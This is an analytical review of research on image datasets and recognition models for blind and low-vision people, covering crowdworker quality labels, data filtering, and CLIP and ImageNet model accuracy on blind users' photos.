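Two researchers watched 21 online videos of blind and low-vision people finding their way around. They listed about 80 objects that changed a person's course, tripped them, gave useful feedback by sound or touch, or might cause trouble later. They then discussed the list with two blind people, two people with low vision and two sighted people who knew non-visual navigation well. The group added objects such as doorways and moving walkways, and removed some it considered redundant.

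Most of the 90 objects were missing from the standard datasets, which included ImageNet, MS-COCO and several collections of street scenes. The researchers singled out nine objects as the most important, because failing to detect them can injure someone. These are obstacles that a cane is likely to miss, overhanging branches, and things that don't belong on a pavement, such as a hose. Only three of the nine appeared in any of the eight datasets. (The full list has 13 objects of these kinds, and the paper doesn't explain why the comparison covers nine.)

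Islam, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation*, checked how many of the 90 objects existing models have a name for. YOLO V7, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which locate objects in a picture, each had names for 12. HRNet V2, which labels a picture pixel by pixel, had names for 15, and RAM, a newer model with an open-ended vocabulary, had names for 54. These counts don't measure how reliably the models recognize the objects, but a model can't report an overhanging branch as such if it has no name for one.

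An object can appear in a dataset's pictures without having its own label. Street photos presumably show plenty of low branches that annotators labelled as trees or vegetation. Someone who might walk into a branch at head height needs it distinguished from a tree beside the pavement, but a model can't learn that distinction from a label that covers both. Relabelling old pictures might therefore solve the problem, and could be cheaper than collecting new ones.

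The list rests on little evidence. Most of the people in the videos were experts at getting around, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that less skilled people may need different information. The six participants didn't agree on everything. One wanted a warning about loose hoses because people trip over them, but two others said that their cane would find a hose and the app shouldn't give a warning. All six agreed that an app should warn of overhanging branches, which people often discover only by hitting them.

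### What automatic filters remove

All three datasets in the caption count had already passed through a CLIP filter, so the counts can't show whether disability objects were scarce on the web or the filter removed them. The difference matters because changing a filter is much easier than getting people to post different pictures.

Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) write in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* that even when data on disabled people exist, techniques for removing low-quality data often discard material from marginalized groups. In support, they cite a 2021 workshop paper on human-centred design and Hong and colleagues' audit of DataComp, but the audit did not measure disability.

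Hong and colleagues audited 12.8 million picture-text pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp-1B. They applied the usual filter, which kept the 30% of pairs that CLIP scored highest, and compared how often it kept pairs about different groups. They identified groups partly by searching the captions for a list of words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The list, taken from an earlier study of text filtering, contains no word for any disability.

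Hong and colleagues also ran face-analysis software on 100,000 of the pictures. It found about 11,000 with exactly one face and estimated each person's gender and age. The software classed 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter made an already under-represented group even scarcer. The filter similarly favoured English, passing 48% of English captions and a smaller share of those in every other language compared.

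CLIP's weakness with disability objects suggests that the filter would treat disabled people in the same way, but good alt text could have the opposite effect. Hong and colleagues point out that a group's pass rate may depend on the quality of the alt text on the websites where the group appears. A charity for blind people probably writes its alt text more carefully than an online shop does, which would help its pictures pass the filter.

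The keyword part of the audit would be fairly easy to repeat for disability. A researcher could search the captions in CommonPool for terms such as "guide cane", "wheelchair" and "deaf", and compare the pass rates of the matches with the overall 30%. The results would cover only pictures whose captions mention a disability or equipment. Face-analysis software that guesses gender and age would not help find disabled people in the other pictures, and many disabilities don't show in a photo.

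## How photographs come to be labelled as flawed

People can also keep a picture out of a dataset by judging it too poor to use. For blind people's photos, researchers have mostly relied on one large set of such judgements, VizWiz-QualityIssues. To create it, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020, *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*) asked crowdworkers to judge 39,181 photos that blind people had sent to the VizWiz app.

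### Five crowdworkers and a list of flaws

Five crowdworkers looked at each picture and could zoom in, move around it or rotate it. Each worker first had to describe the picture in one sentence or press a button to declare it unrecognizable. The worker then ticked every quality flaw that applied, or "none". Workers spent an average of 47 seconds on each picture and earned 13.2 cents for it, or about $10 an hour.

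The descriptions became the captions in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*. According to that paper, workers had to write at least eight words, describe whatever might be important to a blind person, and not mention quality issues. They saw the picture and the instructions, but not the photographer's question. Pressing the button was quicker than writing eight words, so some workers may have pressed it for pictures that were merely difficult. The team ran the job in five batches and blocked problem workers after each one, according to a supplement by Gurari and colleagues.

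Chiu and colleagues accepted a label if at least two of the five workers chose it, so two workers could have a picture labelled "unrecognizable" even if the other three had described it.

| Label | Meaning | Pictures with the label | Of these, unrecognizable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Parts of necessary items are missing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | The picture is blurry | 41.0% | about 26% |
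| Rotation | The picture needs turning | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | Too little light | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | Too much light | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction | A finger or other object is in the way | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No issues | No flaws | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| All pictures | | 100% | 14.8% |

(Another 0.8% had some other flaw.)

At least 55.6% of the pictures have a flaw, since that share is labelled as having a framing flaw. Chiu and colleagues give a lower figure of roughly half (51.6%), which is the share of pictures without a "no issues" label. But a picture can have both labels. If two workers tick "none" and the other three tick framing, the picture gets both. The shares for "no issues" and framing add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the pictures, or nearly 1,600, must have both.

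### Common flaws and serious ones

Framing flaws and blur are by far the most common, but pictures with bad lighting or an obstruction are much more likely to be unrecognizable. The table's figures for blur and framing follow from Bayes' rule, because Chiu and colleagues report how many unrecognizable pictures are blurred (71.0%) or badly framed (71.2%). For blur:

P(unrecognizable | blurred) = P(blurred | unrecognizable) × P(unrecognizable) / P(blurred) = 0.710 × 0.148 / 0.410 ≈ 0.26

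About three quarters of blurred pictures and four fifths of badly framed ones count as recognizable, even though two workers out of five are enough to label a picture unrecognizable.

Pictures labelled as rotated are less likely to be unrecognizable than the average picture. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to viewers being able to tilt their heads or use the rotation tool. Another reason is probably that workers have to recognize something in a picture to know which way up it should be, so they will rarely give a completely black photo the rotation label.

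Some seemingly contradictory labels are correct. About 0.5% of the pictures are labelled both too dark and too bright, compared with the 0.3% expected if the two labels were unrelated. In many of these, the phone's flash had gone off in a dark room without the photographer knowing, which left a bright spot in dark surroundings. The labels are harder to justify for the roughly 740 pictures marked both unrecognizable and free of flaws, which Chiu and colleagues take as a sign that the task is subjective.

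Photos labelled "unrecognizable" can still be useful. Chiu and colleagues compared their labels with the answers that other crowdworkers had given to users' questions, and found that 58.7% of the questions about unrecognizable pictures were unanswerable, compared with 28.7% of all questions. Somebody could therefore answer about 41% of the questions about unrecognizable pictures. A photo too blurred to caption may still show whether a light is on or what colour a shirt is. About 70% of the unanswerable questions came with recognizable pictures. Presumably, many of these photos were clear but didn't show what the user needed, for example because they showed the wrong side of a packet.

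### Predicting what crowdworkers will reject

Chiu and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier to predict which pictures workers would find unrecognizable. They started with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web pictures. ResNet-152 turns a photo into a list of numbers. They left it unchanged and trained only two small layers on top of it, which turn those numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

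The researchers had first tried five existing programs for scoring picture quality. None could separate recognizable from unrecognizable pictures, because the two groups got much the same range of scores. Developers had mostly built such programs using good pictures that they had spoiled on purpose. One standard collection contains 779 pictures, all made from 29 originals by adding effects such as artificial blur. Pictures spoiled by a finger over the lens or a badly aimed phone look quite different. The programs also measured how good a picture looks overall, but an ugly picture of a soup tin can still be recognizable.

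The new classifier found 75.1% of the unrecognizable pictures in the test set (its recall). Chiu and colleagues also report an F1 score of 71.2%, which combines recall with precision, the share of warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's precision works out to about 68%. Of 1,000 typical VizWiz pictures, 148 are unrecognizable. The classifier would catch 111 of these and miss 37. It would also wrongly flag 53 pictures that workers could describe.

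A separate model predicts the individual flaws. It did well on blur and framing, with F1 scores of about 80%, but it found only 40% of the obstructed pictures and about half of the overexposed ones. These two flaws are rare, so the model had few examples to learn from. They are also the flaws that most often cause a picture's content to be lost.

### From a warning to an exclusion

Chiu and colleagues proposed two main uses for the classifier. One is to warn photographers immediately that their picture is unlikely to be usable. VizWiz users typically waited nearly two minutes for a reply, and only then learned if their photo was too dark. AI assistants now answer in seconds, so a warning saves less time than it did in 2020. It could still be valuable if it stopped an assistant from guessing what a medicine is from an unclear photo.

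The classifier could also save dataset builders money by filtering out unrecognizable pictures before anyone pays to caption them. The team estimated that it had spent $3,829 and 379 hours of crowdworkers' time on captioning such pictures, about 15% of the total.

The researchers trained two captioning models on several versions of the data to see whether the models would perform worse. They scored the captions with measures such as CIDEr-D, which is higher when a model's captions share distinctive wording with captions written by people.

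| Training pictures | AoANet | SGAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 43.6 | 32.4 |
| Those the classifier passed | 42.9 | 32.4 |
| Those chosen using workers' own votes | 43.6 | 32.5 |
| Random sample of the same size | 41.9 | 30.4 |

Removing the pictures barely changed the scores. This may be because a picture that several workers declined to describe has few real captions to learn from. The scores are also averages over the whole evaluation set, so they can't show whether captions for the worst pictures got worse.

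The filter excludes pictures because of their label, and if it makes errors at the rate calculated above, crowdworkers could have described about a third of the pictures it removes. Five people looked at every picture in VizWiz-QualityIssues, and other researchers can see how they voted, but nobody would look at the pictures the filter rejects. Some blind people probably take dark or obstructed photos more often than others, for instance because they have no light perception and don't switch on a lamp. They would lose more of their pictures, and nobody could check this, because VizWiz contains no information about its users' sight.

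Exclusion also happens without a classifier. The captioning dataset's stock sentence for unrecognizable pictures was left out of both training and evaluation, to keep the focus on writing new captions. That is reasonable if the aim is good captions, but a model trained this way gets no examples in which the right response is that the picture isn't clear enough, and no credit in the evaluation for giving that response.

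### How many votes make a flaw

The choice of a two-vote rule matters a good deal. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* reports how many workers pressed the button for each picture, so other rules can be applied to the same votes.

| Votes required for "unrecognizable" | Share of pictures | Number of pictures (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 31.5% | 12,300 |
| 2 or more (Chiu and colleagues) | 14.8% | 5,800 |
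| 3 or more (a majority) | 8.9% | 3,500 |
| 4 or more | 5.3% | 2,100 |
| All 5 | 2.2% | 860 |

The captioning paper uses a majority vote and finds that about 9% of the pictures are too poor to caption. Chiu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, report 14.8% in the same year. Either figure is incomplete without the rule used to calculate it.

Garg and colleagues, who tested vision-language models on photos of household products, used several cut-offs in one study. To select pictures that people could describe, they allowed up to two "unrecognizable" votes. They called a picture high-quality if four or five workers had ticked "none" and no more than one had ticked any given flaw, and low-quality if four or five had ticked the same flaw. Of the 14,398 candidate pictures, 44% met neither definition, so they compared clearly good pictures with clearly flawed ones and left out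 the many in between.

For the statistical analysis of individual flaws, however, the team counted a flaw as present if as few as two workers had ticked it. In the final set of 1,130 low-quality pictures, 825 have a framing flaw by this rule, but only 557 would if four votes were required. For pictures that are too dark, the numbers are 24 and 4. Both rules leave too few dark pictures to analyse, probably in part because the team had already dropped pictures that crowdworkers couldn't recognize. The study is informative about blur, framing and rotation, but it can't establish how darkness affects models' performance, even though dark pictures are among the hardest for people.

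Five of the 729 high-quality pictures had two "unrecognizable" votes, so they would count as unrecognizable under Chiu and colleagues' rule. But the researchers found no flaws in these pictures and could name the exact product.

Garg and colleagues found that two workers' votes were enough to identify blur and framing problems, but not rotation. Two researchers therefore rechecked the pictures and counted one as rotated only if both agreed that the product was turned more than 45 degrees from its natural position. They found 17 pictures that at least four workers had wrongly marked as rotated. More votes would not have prevented these errors. The workers may have understood rotation differently from the researchers, or some may have judged the photo's shape rather than the product's position.

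### Thirty-four ratings instead of five

In *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures* (2023), Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues relabelled 39,660 VizWiz pictures to make a dataset called LIVE-Meta, with about 34 ratings per picture. Raters scored each picture on a slider from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent) and ticked the problems they saw: blur from poor focus, blur from a shaking hand, too much light, too little light or graininess. The team left out framing and rotation because it considered them a different kind of problem, and too much to study at the same time. LIVE-Meta therefore can't be used to check the framing label, the most common one in VizWiz-QualityIssues.

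Mandal and colleagues measured agreement by repeatedly dividing the raters into two random halves and comparing how each half ranked the pictures. A correlation of 1 means both halves put the pictures in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.93 for overall quality and lower for individual problems.

| Label | Correlation between the two halves |
| --- | --- |
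| None | 0.85 |
| Blurry | 0.75 |
| Too bright | 0.68 |
| Shaky | 0.62 |
| Too dark | 0.60 |
| Grainy | 0.35 |

People agree well on whether a photo is good and less well on what is wrong with it, which is a problem for an app meant to tell users what to fix. This agreement was measured by comparing averages from two groups of about 17 people, so labels based on five people must be less stable.

Mandal and colleagues then tried turning the ratings into yes-or-no labels, as Chiu and colleagues had done. They tried counting a problem as present if at least 30%, 40% or 50% of raters had ticked it, and also tried taking the three most-ticked problems in each picture. Agreement between the two halves of the raters fell by between 17% and 34%, and the top-three method did worst. If 39% of one half and 41% of the other call a picture blurry, the halves almost agree, but a 40% cut-off gives the picture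 opposite labels. The team instead kept the proportions and trained its models to predict them. This seems the better practice, and it needs no extra labelling when the votes already exist.

The ratings also depended on the raters' equipment. Scores from people using laptops and desktop computers correlated at 0.91 with the overall average, compared with 0.70 for people using phones and other devices. The team removed ratings from people who were not wearing the glasses or contact lenses they needed, which was sensible for its purpose. "Quality" in LIVE-Meta therefore means quality as judged by people with good or corrected sight, usually on a large screen.

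The team also collected ratings of 2,235 frames from the ORBIT videos. These frames were rated better than the VizWiz photos and had fewer problems, as one would expect, since the people filming had instructions to follow.

The definition of a flaw can matter even more than the votes. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), blind and low-vision people kept a diary of the photos they took for an app that describes scenes. The researchers judged 92% of 316 photos to be clear and 64% to be poorly lit. In VizWiz-QualityIssues, 41% of the pictures are blurred and about 10% are too dark or too bright. Newer phones might explain the sharper pictures, but lighting in people's homes probably hasn't become so much worse. The researchers in the diary study counted shadows and side-lit objects as poor lighting, whereas the crowdworkers for VizWiz-QualityIssues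 only had to decide whether the picture was too dark or too bright.

### Recognizable but not legible

Someone who needs to know the dose has to read the label, not just recognize the pill bottle. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020), in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, found that 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible and only 5% contained enough information to answer the user's question definitively. The team's earlier abstract, *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users* (2019), reports that 6% of pictures had complete information and that two people, coding the pictures independently, agreed 85% to 95% of the time.

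The 46% is good evidence that people often can't read what they need from a photo that would pass as recognizable. The 5% is harder to interpret, because only 131 of the 265 photos came with a question, and for the others the coders had to work out what the user wanted to know. Medicine labels also tend to wrap around bottles or cover several sides of a box, so a single photo may not be able to show all of the text, whoever takes it.

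None of these studies put sighted people's everyday photos through the same procedure, so the figures don't measure how much worse blind people's photos are. Photos on the web would be a poor comparison because their owners have already thrown out the failures.

### Does the fault lie in the picture or the model?

Researchers disagree about whether these pictures should be called flawed. Those who collect the labels see them as a record of real obstacles. Chiu and colleagues say they focused on problems that stop sighted helpers from describing a picture or answering a question about it. They add that blind people have clearly said they want help with this.

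Two interview studies independently support the second claim. In interviews for *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2018), visually impaired people wanted to know whether a photo was blurry or well lit before they posted it, preferably without asking a sighted friend. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), based on interviews with 26 blind people, found that they value knowing the quality of their pictures when an app reads text to them. It argues that this helps them work out whether a mistake came from a poor picture or from the limits of the model. The captioning dataset is little help with judging picture quality, because its instructions told workers not to mention quality issues. Garg and colleagues gave their vision-language models a similar instruction.

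Critics object that sighted people set the standard for photographs. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers treat non-disabled people as the source of correct labels and rarely ask who decided what counts as correct. *Misfitting With AI* draws on the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who points out that a wheelchair user "fits" a building with a lift and "misfits" one with only stairs. The problem arises between the person and the building, so it would be odd to record it as a defect of the person. Similarly, developers have built image models around how sighted people aim a camera, and blind people's photos don't fit those models.

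The framing label is the most vulnerable to this criticism. Workers applied it when parts of "necessary items" were missing, but they didn't know what the photographer had asked, so they had to guess what was necessary. A close-up of an expiry date cuts off most of the packet but may be the right photo. In the diary study, one person held the phone extremely close to a Christmas tree ornament to get a description of it, which a sighted photographer would be unlikely to do. Nobody has measured how many of the 55.6% given the framing label are pictures like these. Since framing is by far the most common flaw, a recount by people who can see the questions would be worthwhile.

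The list of flaws, which Chiu and colleagues took from earlier research papers, also leaves out distance from the object. When Garg and colleagues asked blind and low-vision people how much various problems affect the captions they get, distance scored 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 4, almost as high as framing (3.54) and blur (3.50) and above lighting (3.15) and rotation (3.13). A crowdworker may still have ticked framing for a photo taken too close, or blur for small print photographed from too far away.

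The critics' argument doesn't work for some pictures, though. If a finger covers the lens, the information isn't there, and a better model could only guess. The 2.2% of pictures that all five workers gave up on are the most likely to be of this kind, and many of the illegible medicine labels probably are too. Print on a medicine box is made to be read by eye, so someone who wants to know what it says needs a photo that shows it. Even if one objects to the word "flaw", a warning that the photo doesn't show the print is useful.

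Crowdworkers could still recognize the content of most flawed pictures, including about 74% of the blurred ones and 81% of the badly framed ones. Garg and colleagues kept only pictures in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after an internet search, so a person had identified every product that a model missed. Rotation is the clearest case, because turning a picture upright loses no information. One model correctly named 89% of the products in the 55 pictures whose only flaw was rotation, while another named 35% in the same pictures, a difference the photographers can't have caused.

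Garg and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should plan for pictures of varying quality from the start, instead of expecting blind people to take good ones every time. Their evidence supports this for blur, framing and rotation. They can't say whether current models could interpret some of the pictures that crowdworkers found unrecognizable, because they left out every picture with three or more "unrecognizable" votes. This is worth testing because those votes reflect what strangers could make out in under a minute.

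A small, overlapping group of researchers produced the evidence on both sides. Danna Gurari co-authored the captioning dataset, VizWiz-QualityIssues, LIVE-Meta and the medicine study, all of which use photos from the VizWiz app. Garg and colleagues also use VizWiz photos, and their co-author Xinru Tang is the first author of *Cripping AI*. No comparable set of labels was found for photos taken by people with other disabilities, such as a tremor that makes it hard to hold a phone still.

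The quality labels are better suited to informing photographers than to deciding which pictures a dataset should keep. But in the AccessShare study, similar labels made some blind people reluctant to share their photos. A more helpful warning would suggest a way to fix the picture, for example by saying that a tin's label is out of view and that turning the tin might help. One of Chiu and colleagues' models goes some way towards this by predicting whether a question is unanswerable because the picture is unrecognizable or because the thing the user asked about isn't in it.

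A more direct measure of a photo's quality would be whether the person who took it learned what they wanted to know, but the VizWiz data don't show this.

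## Tests of object recognition on pictures taken by blind people

Sighted crowdworkers could describe most of the photos they marked as flawed. Since 2021, researchers have been testing how often computer models can name the objects in blind people's photos and videos.

### ORBIT, 2021: recognizing a person's own things

Massiceti and colleagues published the first scores on the ORBIT benchmark in 2021. They trained four kinds of teachable object recognizer on videos from 44 users and tested them on 17 others. For each of the 17, a model learned the person's objects from some of the clean videos, then had to name the object in every frame of videos it had not seen. It chose only among that person's objects, about nine on average, so random guessing would have been right in roughly one frame out of nine.

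| Range across the four models | Clean videos | Cluttered videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames named correctly | 65–71% | 50–54% |
| Videos whose most frequent answer was correct | 80–82% | 58–63% |
| Share of the video that passed before the first correct answer | 8–9% | 14–21% |

In the cluttered videos, the models were wrong in nearly half of the frames. Few of these errors were unavoidable, because a perfect model would have scored 95.3%, missing only the frames where the object was out of view. Accuracy also varied greatly between users, and one of the four models got as few as 25% of the frames right for some of them.

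The researchers also trained the same models on Meta-Dataset, a standard collection of ten other picture datasets, and tested them on ORBIT's clean videos. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 61%. Training on blind people's own recordings therefore raised accuracy by 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. However, ORBIT's training and test videos also share filming instructions and types of object, so the gain can't be attributed to the photographers alone.

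In 2022 the benchmark became a public competition, announced in SIGACCESS's *VizWiz Grand Challenge Workshop at CVPR 2022* (2022). The winners, from Huawei Canada and the Australian National University, raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, according to RSIP Vision's conference newsletter, *CVPR Daily*. Even adding 10 points to the best original score for cluttered scenes would leave more than a third of the frames wrong.

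ORBIT contains no videos by sighted people, so these scores can't show whether the models work worse for blind users than for anyone else.

### VizWiz-Classification, 2023: a hundred models and 200 categories

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, which makes it possible to compare object recognition on blind people's photos and on web pictures. It has 8,900 photos in 200 categories, including teapots, pill bottles and remote controls. The categories come from the 1,000 in ImageNet, on which many models are trained, so existing models already had names for them. Bafghi and Gurari searched the VizWiz captions for the category names, dropped ambiguous ones such as "boxer", and kept photos for which at least two of the five captions named the same category. Three crowdworkers then ticked the objects they could see in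 each photo.

This procedure favours easy photos, because the test could include a photo only if at least two people had recognized the object when writing captions. Most of the very dark and obstructed pictures that crowdworkers gave up on are therefore missing, and the test probably overstates how well models would do on all the photos blind people take.

Bafghi and Gurari ran 100 ImageNet models on the photos and counted an answer as correct if it matched any object that people had ticked. The best model was right 57.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% on ImageNet's own pictures. Every model did worse on flawed photos than on clean ones. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 12.8 points and averaged 10.3.

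The true effect of flaws is probably larger, because the two-vote rule counts many photos as both flawed and clean. Of the 7,147 photos with flaw labels, 3,949 are in the clean group and 5,193 are in the flawed group. These add up to 9,142, so at least 1,995 photos, or at least half of the clean group, must be in both. If models do worse on the shared photos than on the purely clean ones, but better than on the purely flawed ones, the average gap between the two pure groups would be 17 to 21 points.

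| Flaw | Photos | Average accuracy compared with clean photos (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstruction | 169 | −17.5 |
| Rotation | 1,112 | −14.6 |
| Too bright | 320 | −11.1 |
| Framing | 3,755 | −7.5 |
| Blur | 2,528 | −6.0 |
| Too dark | 287 | −5.3 |

Models differ most from people on rotated pictures. Crowdworkers gave up on these less often than on the average picture, but rotation was the second most harmful flaw for the models. Darkness seems almost harmless by comparison, but this may only reflect which dark photos were selected, and there are few of them.

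Flaws explain only part of the difference from ImageNet. Even on the clean photos, the models were 31.6 points less accurate than on ImageNet's pictures. Image models of that time lost a great deal of accuracy whenever pictures stopped looking like ImageNet's, and a comparison in Bafghi and Gurari's supplement suggests that this happened whoever took the pictures. The models did slightly worse, by 3.4 points on average, on ObjectNet than on VizWiz-Classification. ObjectNet is a set of pictures taken by crowdworkers who were paid to photograph household objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. Blind people's photos are an everyday example of pictures that differ from ImageNet's.

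Sixty of the models were designed to make recognition more robust, for example by training on artificially blurred or distorted pictures. Bafghi and Gurari's conclusion that these techniques gave no robustness to real flaws holds only for the group average. Every altered version of ResNet-50, a widely used model, did worse on flawed photos than the ordinary version. But AdvProp, which also trains a model on pictures altered to mislead it, raised accuracy on flawed photos by 3 to 7 points in all eight sizes of another model, EfficientNet.

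### CLIP, 2023: equal tasks from four datasets

ImageNet models can only choose from a fixed list of categories. CLIP can take any list of names, so it can be tested on objects that ImageNet leaves out, such as guide canes. Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 variants of CLIP in 2023. They compared ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification with MS-COCO and Open Images, two datasets of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

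In this zero-shot test, CLIP chose the candidate name most similar to the picture. Such a test is harder with more candidates, and MS-COCO has 80 categories while Open Images has about 20,600. The researchers therefore drew small tasks from every dataset, always with the same number of candidates and the same number of pictures of each. In a task with 20 candidates, a random guess is right 5% of the time, whichever dataset the pictures come from.

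CLIP was on average 15.0 percentage points less accurate on blind users' pictures, and all 25 variants had a gap. The gap was smallest, at 6.7 points, in the largest model, which was trained on two billion picture-text pairs, and widest, at 22.8 points, in a small model trained on 14 million. The average is a poor guide to how any real app would perform, because eight of the 25 variants were trained on fewer than 100 million pairs and few developers would build a product on them. But one version of OpenAI's original CLIP, which people use, had one of the five widest gaps.

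### What the 15 points cannot separate

Tasks of the same size can differ in difficulty even though the chance of guessing correctly is the same, because the datasets differ in much more than who took the pictures.

Open Images covers animals, vehicles, food and furniture, so 20 random categories are usually easy to tell apart. ORBIT covers people's belongings, and its list includes "earpods", "apple earpods", "bose earpods", "airpods" and "my airpods", as well as at least eight kinds of remote control, so a random draw can put several similar objects in one task. When the researchers later compared disability objects with everyday ones, they drew the wrong answers from different groups of similar objects. They describe no such precaution for the 15-point comparison.

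The object names also differ. Annotators chose the categories in MS-COCO and Open Images, whereas ORBIT's contributors typed their own labels, which the researchers gave to CLIP unedited. Some contain brand names or typing errors, such as "white mobility came" and "migenta marker". It is unclear how much this affects recognition, but "my braille displat" was among the five best-recognized disability objects, so CLIP can evidently recognize objects despite some misspellings.

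ORBIT consists of video frames, while CLIP learned from web pictures much like the Flickr photos in MS-COCO. CLIP might therefore also do much worse on a sighted person's hurried video of a cluttered desk than on MS-COCO. The cleanest test would have blind and sighted people photograph the same objects in the same rooms with the same phones. TEgO, an earlier dataset that Massiceti and colleagues describe in the ORBIT paper, comes close, with 19 objects photographed in two settings. But it had only two photographers, one blind and one sighted, so any difference between their pictures could be due to something other than blindness.

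CLIP therefore does 15 points worse on these two datasets than on those two, but comparisons within a single dataset are better evidence about causes because fewer other things differ. The CLIP study makes three such comparisons.

### Objects

For the first comparison, Massiceti and colleagues used only ORBIT, a dataset in which blind and low-vision people had filmed both the disability objects and the everyday ones. They gave CLIP pairs of tasks in which it had to pick the right object from 20 candidates. In each pair, one task had a disability object as the right answer and 19 everyday objects as the other candidates, while the second task had only everyday objects. They made five pairs for each of 55 disability objects and used 100 frames per task, for a total of 27,500 frames for each type of task.

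| CLIP's accuracy | Clean scenes | Cluttered scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Gap | 17.1 points | 25.1 points |

The paper gives the gap as 21.1 points in clean scenes, but its table shows that this is the average of clean and cluttered scenes. Other figures refer to a narrower group of 42 objects that the researchers judged to be used only by blind people. Accuracy on these objects was 36.5% in clean scenes and 22.6% in clutter. The paper's "25 percentage points" is the average gap for this group. In a later talk about the study, *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models*, Massiceti says "up to 28", which matches the group's gap in clutter.

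The narrower group is loosely defined. It includes a hearing aid, a dictaphone and dog waste, while the supplement by Massiceti and colleagues lists two white canes, one of them misspelled, among the everyday objects. These inconsistencies affect too few objects to explain a gap of this size. The test was also lenient in that models only had to tell a cane from things like mugs and keys, never from another kind of cane.

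CLIP did worst on Braille note-takers, talking book players and liquid level indicators, which beep when a cup is nearly full. Guide canes and dog leads were among the disability objects it recognized best. This roughly fits the caption counts, in which dog leads were fairly common and Braille readers almost absent. Models trained on more web data got better at both types of object, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

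### Flaws

Flawed pictures often have several flaws at once. A photo taken in a dark room may be blurred as well, so comparing blurred photos with clean ones gives blur some of the blame for the darkness. Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each flaw separately:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α₁ + β₁*X* + α₂*D* + β₂*DX* + ε

Here *p* is the probability that CLIP names the object correctly. *X* records which flaws the picture has, with 1 for each flaw present and 0 for each one absent. *D* is 1 if the object is in the narrower group of disability objects and 0 otherwise. The term *DX* lets a flaw's effect differ for those objects, and ε is the remaining error.

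The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which makes the coefficients hard to interpret. If blur had a coefficient of −0.4, for example, it would lower CLIP's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 40% on one picture, but only from 90% to 86% on another. The researchers therefore report the marginal effect, the average change in the probability of a correct answer when a flaw is present and everything else in the equation stays the same.

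| Flaw | Marginal effect in ORBIT (points) | Marginal effect in VizWiz-Classification (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Viewpoint or rotation | −9 | −8 |
| Occlusion (obstruction) | −9 | −14 |
| Lighting | −23 | −8 |
| Framing | +4 | −1 |

(The framing figures are averages of the 25 models' results in the supplement.)

The two datasets give similar results for rotation and roughly similar results for obstruction, but they differ sharply on blur, which had a statistically significant effect on only six of the 25 models in VizWiz-Classification. The selection of photos may again be the reason, since people had recognized every object in them despite the blur. The lighting figures are not quite comparable, because the 8 points for VizWiz-Classification are the sum of about 3 for too much light and 5 for too little, and few photos have both problems.

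Some of these estimates are based on little data. Only 142 of the VizWiz photos had an obstruction. The 93,698 ORBIT frames came from fewer than 3,000 videos, and frames from the same video look much alike. The regression treats each frame as independent, so its results seem more certain than they are.

Surprisingly, CLIP was more likely to be right in ORBIT when part of the object was cut off. This is because filming began close to the object, so the badly framed pictures are mostly early close-ups in which the object fills the screen. In VizWiz, where nobody gave instructions, framing flaws slightly reduced accuracy. Three of the larger models also didn't benefit from the cut-off framing, and lost between 1 and 2 points. ORBIT therefore doesn't show that an app needn't help its users with framing.

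Flaws in the pictures mostly did not reduce accuracy more for disability objects than for everyday ones. An obstruction lowered accuracy by 9 points for everyday objects and about 7 for disability objects. But accuracy for disability objects started 29 points lower, so it had less room to fall.

The exception is lighting flaws, which lowered accuracy on disability objects by another 16 points beyond the 23, averaged over the models in the supplement. This can't be taken literally, because subtracting 39 points from an accuracy of 36.5% gives a negative number. The figure also comes from only 205 frames. Still, it points to a problem worth testing properly, since some blind people probably film in the dark.

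### Words

To test how well CLIP handles descriptions based on touch, three annotators labelled 208 of the ORBIT objects by colour and material. The researchers then replaced the contributors' labels with phrases such as "yellow mug" or "plastic cup" and repeated the zero-shot test. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with colours than with materials. All 25 variants did better with colours, and using bigger models or more training data barely changed the difference.

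Part of this may have nothing to do with CLIP's training. If ten of 20 candidates are plastic, the word "plastic" does little to single out the right one, even for a person. Colours vary more from one object to the next. However, the similarity scores are some evidence that CLIP also handles material words poorly. Adding an object's correct material to its name lowered the average score, slightly in clean scenes (from 24.07 to 23.88) and more in clutter (from 22.81 to 21.92), though a correct description should match the picture better. Adding the colour raised the score in clean scenes and made almost no difference in clutter.

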